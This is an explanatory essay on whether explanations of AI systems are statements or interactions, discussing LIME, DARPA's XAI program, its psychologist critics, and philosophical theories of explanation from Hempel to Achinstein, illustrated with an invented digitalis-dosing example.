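# Are explanations statements? Why explaining an AI system may require a model of the user, a knowledge base and symbolic inference

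## What did early explainable AI take an explanation to be?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making the outputs and workings of AI systems understandable to people. The need for it comes from neural networks, which now dominate the field. A program written as a set of rules can list the rules it applied. A neural network instead learns from examples and stores what it has learned as a very large collection of numbers. An engineer can inspect every number and still not know why the network labelled one scan a tumour and the next one healthy tissue. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box.

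Some XAI researchers train models simple enough for a person to follow, such as short decision trees. Others train a second network to produce sentences or pictures about the original one. Still others treat the system as a black box, feeding it many inputs and inferring from the outputs what it seems to respond to. The result may be a local explanation, which accounts for one decision, or a global explanation, which accounts for how the system works in general. Both kinds vary in fidelity, which is how accurately they reflect what the system did.

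### A lower dose of digitalis

Suppose a program advises on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its harmful one. For one patient it recommends less than usual and displays the reason "because serum calcium is high." That is enough for the cardiologist, who knows that high blood calcium and digitalis each make the heart more prone to fire on its own, and that together they can set off a dangerous rhythm. It doesn't help the patient, who doesn't know what serum is or what calcium has to do with his heart. He wanted to know whether he could safely take tonight's tablet.

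The story is invented, but its program resembles an earlier, real one. *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (Swartout, 1977) presents a program that advised physicians on digitalis and could describe in English both its methods and how it had applied them in a particular session.

The cardiologist and the patient are both recipients, the people an explanation is meant for. Each has a mental model, which is a person's own understanding of how a system or subject works. The cardiologist's covers the heart and, roughly, how the program arrives at a dose. It may be wrong; she might believe that the program allows for kidney function when it does not. A user model, by contrast, is part of the program and represents what a user knows, believes and wants. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) calls it "a computer model of a user's mental model". It can also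 be wrong, for instance if it represents the patient as a physician. The digitalis program has no user model, so it gives everyone the same line about calcium.

It might also lack the means to explain further. To fill in the steps between calcium and dose, a program could use a knowledge base, which is a store of explicit facts and rules about a subject, and symbolic inference, which derives conclusions from them by steps that a person can list and check. Expert systems of the 1970s such as MYCIN, which advised on infections, worked this way and could display a rule trace, a record of the rules they had applied. A program with both a knowledge base and a user model could attempt model reconciliation, planning researchers' term for changing the recipient's model just enough that the decision follows from it. For the patient, one or two facts about calcium and the heart might be enough. Whatever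 the program displays, he still has to work some of it out himself. Psychologists call this self-explanation, the recipient's own effort to make sense of a system and of what he has heard about it.

### Four assumptions in one

Early XAI research mostly concentrated on the line on the screen. Behind that choice lay what one can call the statement view, the assumption that being an explanation is a property of a text, image or other item, whoever receives it. Its rival is the interaction view, on which whether something explains depends on the item together with the recipient's knowledge, goals and situation. Hardly anyone has defended the statement view in so many words. It shows up in definitions, diagrams and experimental designs, and it is really several assumptions that tend to travel together:

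1. The item is the explanation. Once the sentence, chart or heat map exists, so does the explanation.
2. The program produces it and delivers it, and the user's part is to receive it.
3. The user takes in the content more or less as it stands.
4. Understanding follows, and with it well-placed trust and better work.

It helps to separate these assumptions because one can fail without the others. A hospital might consider the calcium line a good explanation, then find that nobody on the ward reads it. A junior doctor might read and understand it, but trust the program too much because the line sounded medical. Most researchers would, on reflection, give up the assumption about trust, but they could still hold that the sentence was an explanation.

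### The definition in the LIME paper

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the plainest written account of what early explainable AI took an explanation to be. It defines "explaining a prediction" as "presenting textual or visual artifacts that provide qualitative understanding" of how the parts of an input relate to the output. The paper introduced LIME, one of the best-known tools in the field, which explains single outputs of any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes). In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for that prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Scores like these, which measure how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output, are called feature attributions.

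Their formal definition makes the explanation a mathematical object. It is a simple model $g$ that stands in for the complicated model $f$ in the neighbourhood of one input $x$. To find it, LIME makes many altered copies of the input (for a text, by deleting words at random), runs $f$ on each copy, and fits $g$ to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Out of a family $G$ of simple models, the explanation is whichever $g$ makes this sum smallest:

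$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\pi_x$ is the measure of resemblance. $\mathcal{L}$ grows as $g$ imitates $f$ less faithfully near $x$, so keeping it small favors local fidelity. $\Omega$ grows with the complexity of $g$. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made $g$ a weighted sum over the presence of at most $K$ words.

This formula accounts for the recipient only through $\Omega$. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that interpretability depends on the target audience. A machine-learning practitioner, they noted, may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilities), while a layperson would prefer a few weighted features. They also wrote that $K$ could in principle be as large as the user can handle, but they held it constant in their experiments and left other values to future work. Adjusting $K$ would change only the length of the list. A cardiologist and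 a patient would still get the same features in the same order, regardless of which ones each already understood.

Yet their most persuasive demonstration depends on the reader's prior knowledge. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME then displayed the words behind one of its decisions, among them "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Anyone who has seen the header of an old newsgroup message will recognise that these words have no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the data. A reader who has never seen such a header would see only words with bars beside them. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves noted that people usually have prior knowledge of the domain and use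 it to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasons for it. The statement view therefore appears much more in their definition of explaining than in their account of why the tool helps people.

### DARPA's program and its diagram

The largest organised effort of the period was the XAI program run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA planned the program in 2015, invited proposals in August 2016 and funded the work from 2017 to 2021. The program was meant to help people who use AI in their work, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue, or an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

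DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), cited LIME as a promising direction and described how an evaluation would proceed. Developers train an explainable model and attach an interface. The resulting system "delivers and explains" decisions while the user works on a task. An evaluator then measures how much the decisions and explanations help or hurt the user's performance.

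*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides by the program's manager, Gunning (2017), gives a simpler picture. Under "today", a system outputs "This is a cat" with a probability of 0.93, and the user has a list of questions, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" Under "tomorrow", the system adds that the cat has fur, whiskers and claws, and points to a telling feature in the picture. The user's list now reads "I understand why" and "I know when to trust you". It would be unfair to read a simplified slide as a theory of explanation, but it is hard to see how a list of cat parts could tell a user when the system will fail. That step depends on the third and fourth assumptions.

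*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gave a fuller account, with a diagram of the explanation process that the evaluators were using to test the systems. The process begins when a user receives a decision and an explanation from the system. Evaluators can check the explanation against criteria of goodness fixed in advance, and they can ask the user how satisfying it was. The explanation contributes to the user's mental model, which evaluators can test for accuracy. The mental model and the system's advice then affect performance, and all of these affect the user's trust, whether appropriate or not. The description includes no path from the user back to the explanation. Gunning and Aha treated each link as something to test, writing that the advice and the mental model "may enable, or decrease" performance.

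The experiments followed the same plan. Gunning and Aha list four conditions: the system without explanations, the system with an explanation for every decision, the system with partial explanations, and an ordinary system that cannot explain its decisions. This is a sound way to test whether adding something to a screen helps. But it treats explanation as a quantity that experimenters can set to none, partial or full before they know anything about the reader.

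### What the critics wrote

The objections came from inside the program. DARPA paid eleven teams to build systems and a twelfth to work on the psychology of explanation. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations in the 1970s, lists the twelfth team's members in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. Their task, he writes, was to formulate psychological models of explanation and present them to AI researchers. The team also drew the diagram that Gunning and Aha described, so the disagreement was not simply between psychologists and engineers.

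In 2018 Hoffman and colleagues published both the diagram and the objection to it in the same paper. The diagram leads from good explanations to a good mental model to appropriate trust, and they labelled it a hypothesis. A page later they wrote that what makes something an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction". They said it depends on what the user needs and already knows, and especially on the user's goals. They listed ten questions that may send someone looking for an explanation, from "How do I use it?" to "Why didn't it do z?" The calcium line addresses perhaps one of these, "What did it just do?", and answers it only for some people. Hoffman and colleagues offered all this as a premise drawn from their reading, without an experiment in that paper to support it.

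Two years later, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) went further in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, denying that explanations are "statements, images, displays, or any of that". They used the term for an activity, usually an interactive one, in which the explainer may well ask the learner questions. They allowed that systems that generate explanations and spoon-feed them to users might have some limited value. They also observed that most XAI research "sidesteps" modelling the learner. They had some sympathy with the reason, which was that it would add natural language understanding, meaningful dialogue and reasoning over world knowledge to an already hard problem.

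The two formulations are easy to confuse, but one is considerably stronger. The weaker claim is that whether an item explains something depends on who receives it, and the example of the cardiologist and her patient is nearly enough to establish this. The stronger claim is that explaining is an activity in which both sides take part. A well-written leaflet in the pill box might explain the lower dose to a patient who never asks anyone a question, which is consistent with the weaker claim.

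At a National Academies panel in October 2019, Clancey (2019) said that what makes a model explainable "depends on the context of the person's activity", which the first phase of DARPA's program had not considered. Someone who must act within seconds needs a different explanation from someone with weeks to plan. Explanation was therefore "not just a module" that engineers could add at the end, and he remarked that adding one to the Boeing 737 Max 8 would not have prevented its crashes. By the same reasoning, a nurse giving the drug and a committee revising the hospital's dosing rules would need different explanations from the digitalis program, even if they had identical training. In a note to the slides, Clancey added that he meant to set DARPA's projects beside methods he had found useful, not to criticise them.

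The most explicit description of the whole chain came after the program had ended. *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads* (Hoffman, Miller and Clancey, 2022) describes much XAI research as assuming that the AI generates an explanation and presents it to the user, whose understanding of it leads to better performance. The paper calls this "a limited model", based on psychological research into how people explain complex systems to one another and work them out for themselves. "Limited" fits the evidence better than "false", since people do sometimes read a sentence, understand it and act more sensibly. By 2023 the critics thought that researchers were starting to abandon this assumption.

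### Judging an item before anyone reads it

The statement view is partly right, because a careful person can check some properties of a statement in advance. If the patient's calcium is normal, the line on the screen is false for the cardiologist and the patient alike. If the program lowered the dose because of the patient's potassium but displays calcium as the reason, the line lacks fidelity, even if someone finds it reassuring. A sentence can also be garbled or far too long. A checker can catch faults like these without knowing anything about the recipient, and it would be reckless to leave them for users to find.

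Hoffman and colleagues accepted this and built two instruments around it. Their Explanation Goodness Checklist has seven yes-or-no items, on whether the explanation makes the system understandable, is satisfying, is detailed enough, is complete enough, helps with using the system, indicates how reliable the system is, and indicates how trustworthy it is. Researchers or domain experts fill it in without reference to any particular user, and in a proper experiment they are independent of the team that built the system. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale covers much the same qualities, but users complete it after they have worked with the system and received its explanations. They answer on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Hoffman and colleagues kept the two instruments separate because an explanation can pass the checklist and still leave its users dissatisfied.

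Even the checklist depends to some extent on a recipient. Several of its items contain the words "helps me" or "lets me know", which a judge can answer only by consulting her own understanding, so she stands in for the user. Cardiologists on the panel would find the calcium line understandable and patients would not, and both groups would have filled in the form correctly.

Hoffman and colleagues put more work into validating the scale. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people rated each of nine draft items as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found the item about irrelevant details confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues recalculated the results without it. The psychologists gave high ratings to the item about whether an explanation is useful to "my goals". The computer scientists and electrical engineers agreed with one another more than the psychologists did. Cronbach's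 alpha, which measures how consistent a questionnaire's items are with one another and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86.

The researchers next tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. A small group of experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The researchers wrote bad versions, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight volunteers then rated the explanations. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The difference is large and in the right direction, but there were only eight raters, all students or junior researchers at the institute where Hoffman worked, and the bad explanations were deliberately bad.

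The scores also varied much more for the bad explanations (standard deviation 11.46) than for the good ones (3.40). With so few raters, this could be chance or a difference between topics. It could also mean that the bad explanations were not equally bad for everybody, and the texts give this some support. The poor account of cruise control opens with a vacuum control unit that reads the pulse frequency from a magnet on the drive shaft, while the good one describes a speed sensor on the drive shaft. A mechanic might well prefer the poor version's opening. Its jargon is a fault only for some readers, though any reader would be misled by its later claim that the device maintains the engine's speed rather than the car's.

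### How many people held the view?

DARPA did not hold the strict statement view. Its 2016 call asked developers to take account of the user's tasks and mental model, and to include a dialogue through which the user could explore an explanation in more detail. It also wanted at least one team of psychologists. Gunning and Aha wrote that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that the test had to be how explanations help human users. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later DARPA presentation, Turek reports that the program's user studies had 12,700 participants. A research team supervised about 1,900 of them, and the rest worked through the experiment alone, for example online. He also concluded that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make users perform worse, which suggests that delivering an explanation is not enough.

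Some developers also planned systems that would take the recipient into account. The team at Berkeley distinguished "reflexive" explanations, which the system generates without a user model, from "rational" ones, which it would choose by consulting a model of the user's beliefs. The team at UCLA intended its system to infer the user's intent during a dialogue. In 2019, these were plans and prototypes. DARPA said in its call that user modelling might play a part in a good explanation dialogue, but that the program would not support research on it for its own sake. DARPA seems to have treated the recipient as important for measuring explanations but optional for producing them.

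A researcher can test explanations on people and still hold the statement view, just as a drug company can test pills on patients and still think of the medicine as something in the pill. Such a researcher takes the item itself to be the explanation and runs a trial to see whether it is good on average. The interaction view implies that the same item may serve some readers and fail others, which is a reason to look beyond the average. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues did so in a study with 69 participants, in which they tried to find out whom their explanations served well, whom they did not, and when.

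Studies that test explanations on people remain rare. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched the literature for XAI papers that back up their claims with evidence from people. Of 18,254 papers, they found 126 that did, or 0.7%. They had expected 30 or 40%. But the total includes a great many papers that never claimed to make anything clear to people. Among papers that did claim their methods were interpretable to people, about half had not tested the claim on anyone, which is probably a fairer figure. Some researchers may also have skipped a user study because of a small budget rather than a belief that it was unnecessary. Hosea Siu, one of the Lincoln Laboratory researchers, said many authors rely instead on output in natural language or some vague measure of conciseness. Both are properties of the output itself, and the calcium line has both because it is five words of plain English.

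## Is being an explanation a property of a statement?

Plain wording and brevity are weak grounds for calling a sentence an explanation. Philosophers of science have offered stronger grounds, which make the view that explanations are statements seem much more plausible.

### An argument from laws

The classic version comes from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948). *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms and expands first, leaving more room inside, and then rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does. Some sentences in this account state particular conditions, such as that the tube is glass and stands in hot water, while others state general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, they entail that the mercury will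 drop and then rise.

An explanation, on this model, is an argument:

$$\frac{C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_k \qquad L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_r}{E}$$

The $C$s are the conditions, the $L$s are the laws, and $E$ is the sentence describing what happened. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". It has four requirements:

1. $E$ follows logically from the premises.
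2. The premises include general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim considered replacing the fourth requirement with strong support from the available evidence. They decided against it because an account could then be a correct explanation for some years and stop being one when contrary evidence turned up. They preferred to say that such an account had never been a correct explanation. On their model, whether something is an explanation therefore doesn't depend on what anybody believes or on who receives it. Even explaining and predicting differ only in whether people already know that $E$ happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* attributes the model's appeal to the idea that the argument gives us understanding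 by showing that the event was to be expected. Where the laws are statistical, Hempel later required that they make the event highly probable.

By this standard, "because serum calcium is high" is only a fragment, since it contains no law and entails nothing about a dose. Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, was fairly tolerant of fragments. If someone says that a lump of butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan, they are taking the laws of heat for granted, and he called such an explanation elliptical. He was stricter about explanations that remain incomplete after the obvious parts are filled in. Freud once wrote an October date among his September notes, and attributed the slip to his wish that a certain patient would come sooner. Hempel pointed out that even if wishes do cause slips of the pen, this explains only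 why Freud made some slip that expressed the wish, not why he made that particular one. The calcium explanation may well be incomplete in the same way, because together with the program's rule it entails a lower dose but not how much lower.

Most of what XAI methods produce would fail Hempel and Oppenheim's test. A heat map, for example, contains no law, and nothing follows from it logically. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) report that several philosophers consider the word "explanation" largely misguided in XAI for this sort of reason. Boge and Mosig themselves argue, more mildly, that the output of an XAI method can help a scientist reach an explanation, given enough background knowledge, but is not itself an explanation.

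Meanwhile, a useless derivation comes close to meeting the criteria for an explanation. The numbers stored in a neural network, the scan it received and the laws that govern its chips together entail the label "tumour". These premises are true and testable, but they don't help an engineer who has already inspected every number.

### The flagpole

A more famous difficulty concerns a flagpole 100 feet high that casts a shadow 75 feet long. Light travels in straight lines, so if the sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, the height $h$ of the pole and the length $s$ of its shadow satisfy

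$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

With the sun at about 53 degrees, a 100-foot pole casts a 75-foot shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. But the equation can also be rearranged as $h = s\tan\theta$, which lets us deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. This second argument uses the same law, has equally true premises and is just as valid. Yet nobody would say that the pole is 100 feet high because its shadow is 75 feet long, since the shadow's length can explain only how someone might have found out the height.

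So an argument can satisfy all four requirements and still not explain. Wesley Salmon, a persistent critic of Hempel, gave this example: John Jones avoided pregnancy last year because he took his wife's birth control pills, and no man who takes them gets pregnant. The premises entail the conclusion, but the pills are not the reason he didn't get pregnant.

Some explanations do not make the event probable. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small share of them. A doctor can tell a patient that he has paresis because his syphilis went untreated, even though she would not have predicted the disease.

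### Causes in the world

The obvious fix is to appeal to causes. The pole causes the shadow by blocking the light, but the shadow has no effect on the pole. According to *Theories of Explanation* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people, including philosophers, think of explanation as causal.

Salmon took the idea furthest. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (Salmon, 1989), he separated three conceptions of explanation. In the epistemic conception, an explanation is an argument that gives grounds for expecting an event. In the modal conception, it shows that the event had to happen. In the ontic conception, which he favoured, it shows how the event fits into the patterns of the world. A strict version of the ontic conception holds that the explanation is whatever brought the event about, and that sentences only report it. The moon's pull, for example, would have explained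 the tides long before anyone existed to wonder about them.

If that is right, the statement view is wrong, but this doesn't support its critics. The sentence about calcium is not an explanation because the calcium itself is the explanation, and it would be one even if nobody wrote the sentence or read it.

But every event has many causes. Biologists say the Irish elk died out because females preferred males with large antlers, which then became a burden. Small differences in the animal's speed, hooves or food supply could also have saved it, and those are equally part of its causal history. The philosopher N. R. Hanson observed that a physician might attribute a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to a negligent driver, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner. All four may be right. Even a full map of the causal processes doesn't show which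 of their features matter. *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995) argues that Salmon's network of processes is not rich enough to supply the notion of relevance. If a player chalks her cue, the stroke passes both motion and a little blue chalk to the ball, but only the motion explains why the ball drops into the pocket.

Someone has to choose among the causes of the lower dose, which include the patient's calcium level, the threshold a programmer set, the chemistry of the blood test and the electricity supply.

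### A question in three parts

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argues that the choice of explanation depends on what the questioner is asking. He wrote that an explanation is an answer, which is not the same thing as a proposition or an argument, just as a son is not the same thing as a man. Every son is a man, but he is a son only in relation to a parent. In the same way, a proposition is an explanation only in relation to a question.

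The questions are why-questions, and each has three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the thing the questioner wants explained. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason she wants, such as an event that led up to the topic, a motive or a purpose. A direct answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". It claims that $P_k$ is true, that the other members of $X$ are false and that $A$ is true. The word "because" adds the claim that $A$ bears the relation $R$ to the topic and its contrasts.

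When a reporter asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered, "because that's where the money is," though he later denied saying it. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the story to make the point about contrasts that van Fraassen built into his theory. The topic is that Sutton robs banks. The reporter's contrast class included honest work, but Sutton answered as if it contained grocery stores. His answer is true and gives a good reason to rob banks rather than grocery stores, but it gives no reason to rob banks rather than get a job.

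The same approach resolves the puzzle about paresis. When the mayor's mother asks why he, out of all her sons, has the disease, the answer is untreated syphilis. But every member of his country club has untreated syphilis, so there is no answer to why he developed paresis and the other members didn't.

What explains the digitalis dose also depends on who is asking. The cardiologist wonders why the dose is low rather than normal, and the answer is the patient's calcium level. The patient may wonder why he should take a small dose rather than none, and the answer is then that his heart still needs the drug. An engineer comparing this week's recommendations with last week's may need to know that a colleague changed the threshold on Monday.

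To deal with the flagpole, van Fraassen told a story about a tower whose shadow spoils tea on a French terrace. The owner explains that he built it 175 feet high in honour of Marie Antoinette, who would have been 175 years old that year, and that the length of the shadow follows from the height. A maid says instead that he killed a woman he loved, and made the tower tall enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he had first told her he loved her. For the maid, the shadow explains the height. But even in her version, the height is explained by the owner's wish for a long shadow, which came before the tower. Van Fraassen himself said that the relevant factor in this version is a person's desires. The story therefore shows that a questioner can change which cause she is interested in, but it is much weaker evidence that she can turn an effect into a cause.

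Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that van Fraassen's formal definition puts almost no limits on the relevance relation $R$. For any two truths, we can define $R$ so that one is a relevant answer to a question about the other. Suppose somebody asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day, and counts only the influence of the stars as relevant. A true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth then qualifies. Van Fraassen also graded answers by how likely they are to be true, how strongly they favour the topic over its alternatives and whether another answer does better, but Kitcher and Salmon thought that this still allowed nearly anything to count as an explanation. If he limits $R$ to relations that are objectively relevant, they argued, he has to admit that good explanations have an objective virtue beyond agreeing with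 what we observe, which he would not accept as an empiricist.

Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replied that Kitcher and Salmon had misunderstood the role of context in van Fraassen's theory. Outside the formalism, van Fraassen does state that only scientifically relevant factors can be relevant to an explanation, and that context selects among them. Kitcher and Salmon's dilemma is mainly a problem for his empiricism. Anyone who accepts that calcium really does affect the heart can accept an objective limit on the answers and still let the questioner choose among those within it. I would want any dosing program to work on this principle, and so would a cardiologist.

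A defender of the statement view can also lengthen the statement. "Sutton robs banks rather than grocery stores because banks have more money" states the contrast explicitly, so no reporter could misread it. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that the contrastive reading of a why-question can and should be treated as equivalent to the older reading, which takes the question to be about a single proposition. Differences in contrast therefore show that short sentences leave out part of the question, but they don't yet show that explaining depends on what the recipient knows.

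### What the reader already knows

Two later definitions make it depend on exactly that. Peter Gärdenfors, in *Knowledge in Flux* (1988), began with a person who already accepts that $E$ happened and wants to know why. Since she is certain of $E$, no new information could make it more probable for her. Gärdenfors therefore removes $E$ from her beliefs, with as little other disturbance as possible, and asks how probable $E$ would be in the reduced state. $C$ explains $E$ for her if she did not already accept $C$ and if

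$$P^-_E(E \mid C) > P^-_E(E)$$

where $P^-_E$ stands for her probabilities after the removal. The bigger the increase, the more $C$ explains.

A falling barometer also makes a storm more probable, so raising a probability can't be the whole story. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), kept the idea that explanation is relative to a state of knowledge but required a cause. They represent a subject by a causal model, a set of variables with equations that state how each depends on others. A context is one way the background facts might be. What a person knows is a set $\mathcal{K}$ of contexts, namely all those she cannot rule out. Roughly, a fact $X = x$ explains an outcome for her under four conditions:

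1. The outcome occurs in every context in $\mathcal{K}$, since she already knows that it happened.
2. In every context in $\mathcal{K}$ where $X = x$ holds, it is a cause of the outcome.
3. No smaller part of $X = x$ would do the same work.
4. $X = x$ holds in some of the contexts and not in others, so it is possible as far as she knows, but it is news.

Suppose the cardiologist believes that the program lowers the dose if calcium is high or the kidneys are weak. She sees a low dose but has not looked at the blood test, so three contexts are possible: only calcium is high, only the kidneys are weak, or both. If only calcium is high, it causes the low dose. If both conditions hold, the dose would have been low even with normal calcium, but Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause allows one to set the kidneys to normal and test calcium on its own, so high calcium still counts as a cause.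 If only the kidneys are weak, calcium is normal, so "because serum calcium is high" gives her new information by ruling out this context. The statement therefore explains the dose to her.

An hour later she reads the blood test. Calcium is now high in every context she considers possible, so the fourth condition fails and the same line on the screen is no longer an explanation for her.

The patient has a different problem, because he doesn't know the equations. For all he knows, the program lowered his dose because he is recovering, or because the drug has stopped working. In some of the situations he can't rule out, his calcium is high but has no bearing on the dose, so the second condition fails. Halpern and Pearl allowed for this by letting a person be uncertain about the causal model too, and letting an explanation include a statement about that model. They took an example from Gärdenfors,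 in which somebody asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A person who already knows that Johansson worked with asbestos for years needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer. The patient needs to hear both that high calcium makes this drug more dangerous, so the program gives less of it, and that his calcium is high. Once he accepts the first statement, he can rule out the situations in which calcium is irrelevant, and the second can explain his dose.

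These definitions make the interaction view's weaker claim precise, but not its stronger claim that explaining is a joint activity. They also assume a reader who sees every consequence of what she knows, which no patient does. Under them, whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on the reader's beliefs, even false ones. If the program ignores the kidneys, "because the kidneys are weak" still meets all four conditions for a cardiologist who believes the program considers them.

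### Correct content and successful acts

Hempel would have said that this last case proves his point. He compared his models with the mathematical theory of proof. Logicians study what makes a proof valid, which doesn't depend on who can follow it. Working mathematicians skip steps, and critics can use the ideal standard to judge whether the gaps are harmless or fatal, as they were in the many failed proofs of Euclid's parallel postulate. Michael Scriven had objected that every request for an explanation presupposes something the questioner understands, and that a good answer connects with it. Hempel replied that this was true of the psychology of explaining but had nothing to do with its logic. Pointing at a broken engine may inform a mechanic in a Yugoslav garage, but he thought that any model of scientific explanation that admitted such gestures would be seriously inadequate.

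The flagpole example shows that Hempel's four requirements are not enough to make an explanation correct, but it does not refute this defence. Someone can add a requirement about causes and still hold that correctness doesn't depend on the audience.

Much of the disagreement comes from merging two questions, which the word "explanation" makes easy to do. *Reasons* (2014), a paper on how explanations differ from arguments, notes that the word can mean an act or the product of that act. Lee (2024), in *The Pragmatics of Metaphysics Explanation*, similarly separates explanation as something people do with language from explanation as a relation in the world. The first question is what makes the content of an explanation correct. The content must be true and must cite something that bears on the outcome, given the contrast at issue. The second is what makes an act of explaining succeed, which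 depends on the recipient's knowledge, patience and purposes. An explanation about calcium in a cardiologist's vocabulary would be correct but teach the patient nothing, while the false claim that a low dose means he is getting better might satisfy him completely.

### Explaining as something a person does

Peter Achinstein made the act the centre of his theory. In *The Nature of Explanation* (Achinstein, 1983) he starts with the explaining act and treats the explanation as its product. Let $Q$ be a question, such as "Why is the dose low?", and let $q$ be its indirect form, "why the dose is low". A speaker explains $q$ by uttering some words $u$ when three conditions hold:

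1. The speaker utters $u$ with the intention of making $q$ understandable.
2. The speaker believes that $u$ expresses a correct answer to $Q$.
3. The speaker intends $u$ to make $q$ understandable by producing the knowledge that what it expresses is a correct answer to $Q$.

The third condition excludes roundabout methods. A doctor who sends the patient to the library may want him to understand why his dose is low, and may even succeed, but directing him there doesn't explain it. The theory also distinguishes acts that would look the same in a transcript. A technician who writes "serum calcium is high" on a laboratory form is recording a result, while the cardiologist who says those words to a colleague who has asked about the dose is explaining it.

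That seems to favour the critics of XAI, but only up to a point, because all three conditions concern what the speaker intends and believes, and none requires the hearer to understand. Achinstein's theory is illocutionary, J. L. Austin's term for what someone does in saying something, such as promising or warning. Austin called effects on the hearer, such as convincing or frightening him, perlocutionary. "I explained it to him twice and he still didn't get it" is good English, and on Achinstein's account it can be literally true. Shahvisi (2017), in a set of slides, instead treats explaining as perlocutionary. On her theory, explanation has occurred only when the hearer has revised the background assumptions that made the fact surprising. This is far closer to what Hoffman and Clancey wanted, but it has the awkward implication that a careful teacher has explained nothing if her pupil wasn't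 listening.

The hearer does have a place in Achinstein's theory. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) describes his allowance for elliptical answers, which may leave out whatever a particular hearer can supply. The bare calcium line can therefore count as an explanation for the cardiologist. Achinstein also thought that whether an explanation is good is a pragmatic matter in a strong sense, and defended this in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* (Achinstein, 1984) using Ernest Rutherford's 1911 account of his scattering experiments. In the same paper he denied that van Fraassen's theory is genuinely pragmatic. This is understandable, because once the topic, contrasts and relevance relation are fixed, it hardly matters who is asking. *Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation* answers, on Hempel's behalf,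 that none of this undermines the distinction between pragmatic and non-pragmatic explanation. Kass and Finin, early researchers on user models, nevertheless used Achinstein's work to support their own case.

Software raises a more basic difficulty because the digitalis program presumably has no intentions or beliefs. If there was an explaining act, it may have been that of whoever wrote the program, perhaps years before this patient fell ill. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, raises a related worry about content. Giving someone's reasons means showing the decision in a favourable light from her point of view, which requires her to have recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff argues that black-box models do not meet this condition, that XAI outputs are therefore better understood as causal explanations, and that presenting them as reasons may lead people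 to rely on a system too much.

### Building Achinstein into software

Sovrano and Vitali tried to work around the missing intention. They found Achinstein's third condition too abstract to program, so they replaced it with something more tractable. In their definition, a system explains in the illocutionary sense when it deliberately answers questions that the user has not asked but probably has, such as why, how, what for and when. They defend this with the example of a university lecture. Students who know nothing about a subject have no questions ready, but the professor still explains it by anticipating what they would want to know.

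Their software turns ordinary documents, such as web pages and PDFs, into a knowledge graph, a network of linked pieces of information. It sorts the pieces by the standard questions each one answers. Users can then call up an overview of a topic or type their own question.

Sovrano and Vitali compared three interfaces for explaining AI systems, in a study with more than 60 people. They used two systems. One was a neural network that approves or refuses credit, with a tool that produces contrastive explanations of its decisions. The other predicted heart disease, with feature attributions. The first interface was static and showed users all the information at once. The second was interactive but answered only "how" and "why" questions that the designers had anticipated. The third covered many more kinds of anticipated question and also let users ask their own. The more questions an interface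 could answer, the more effectively people used it, and some of the differences were statistically significant. Satisfaction tended to rise with effectiveness.

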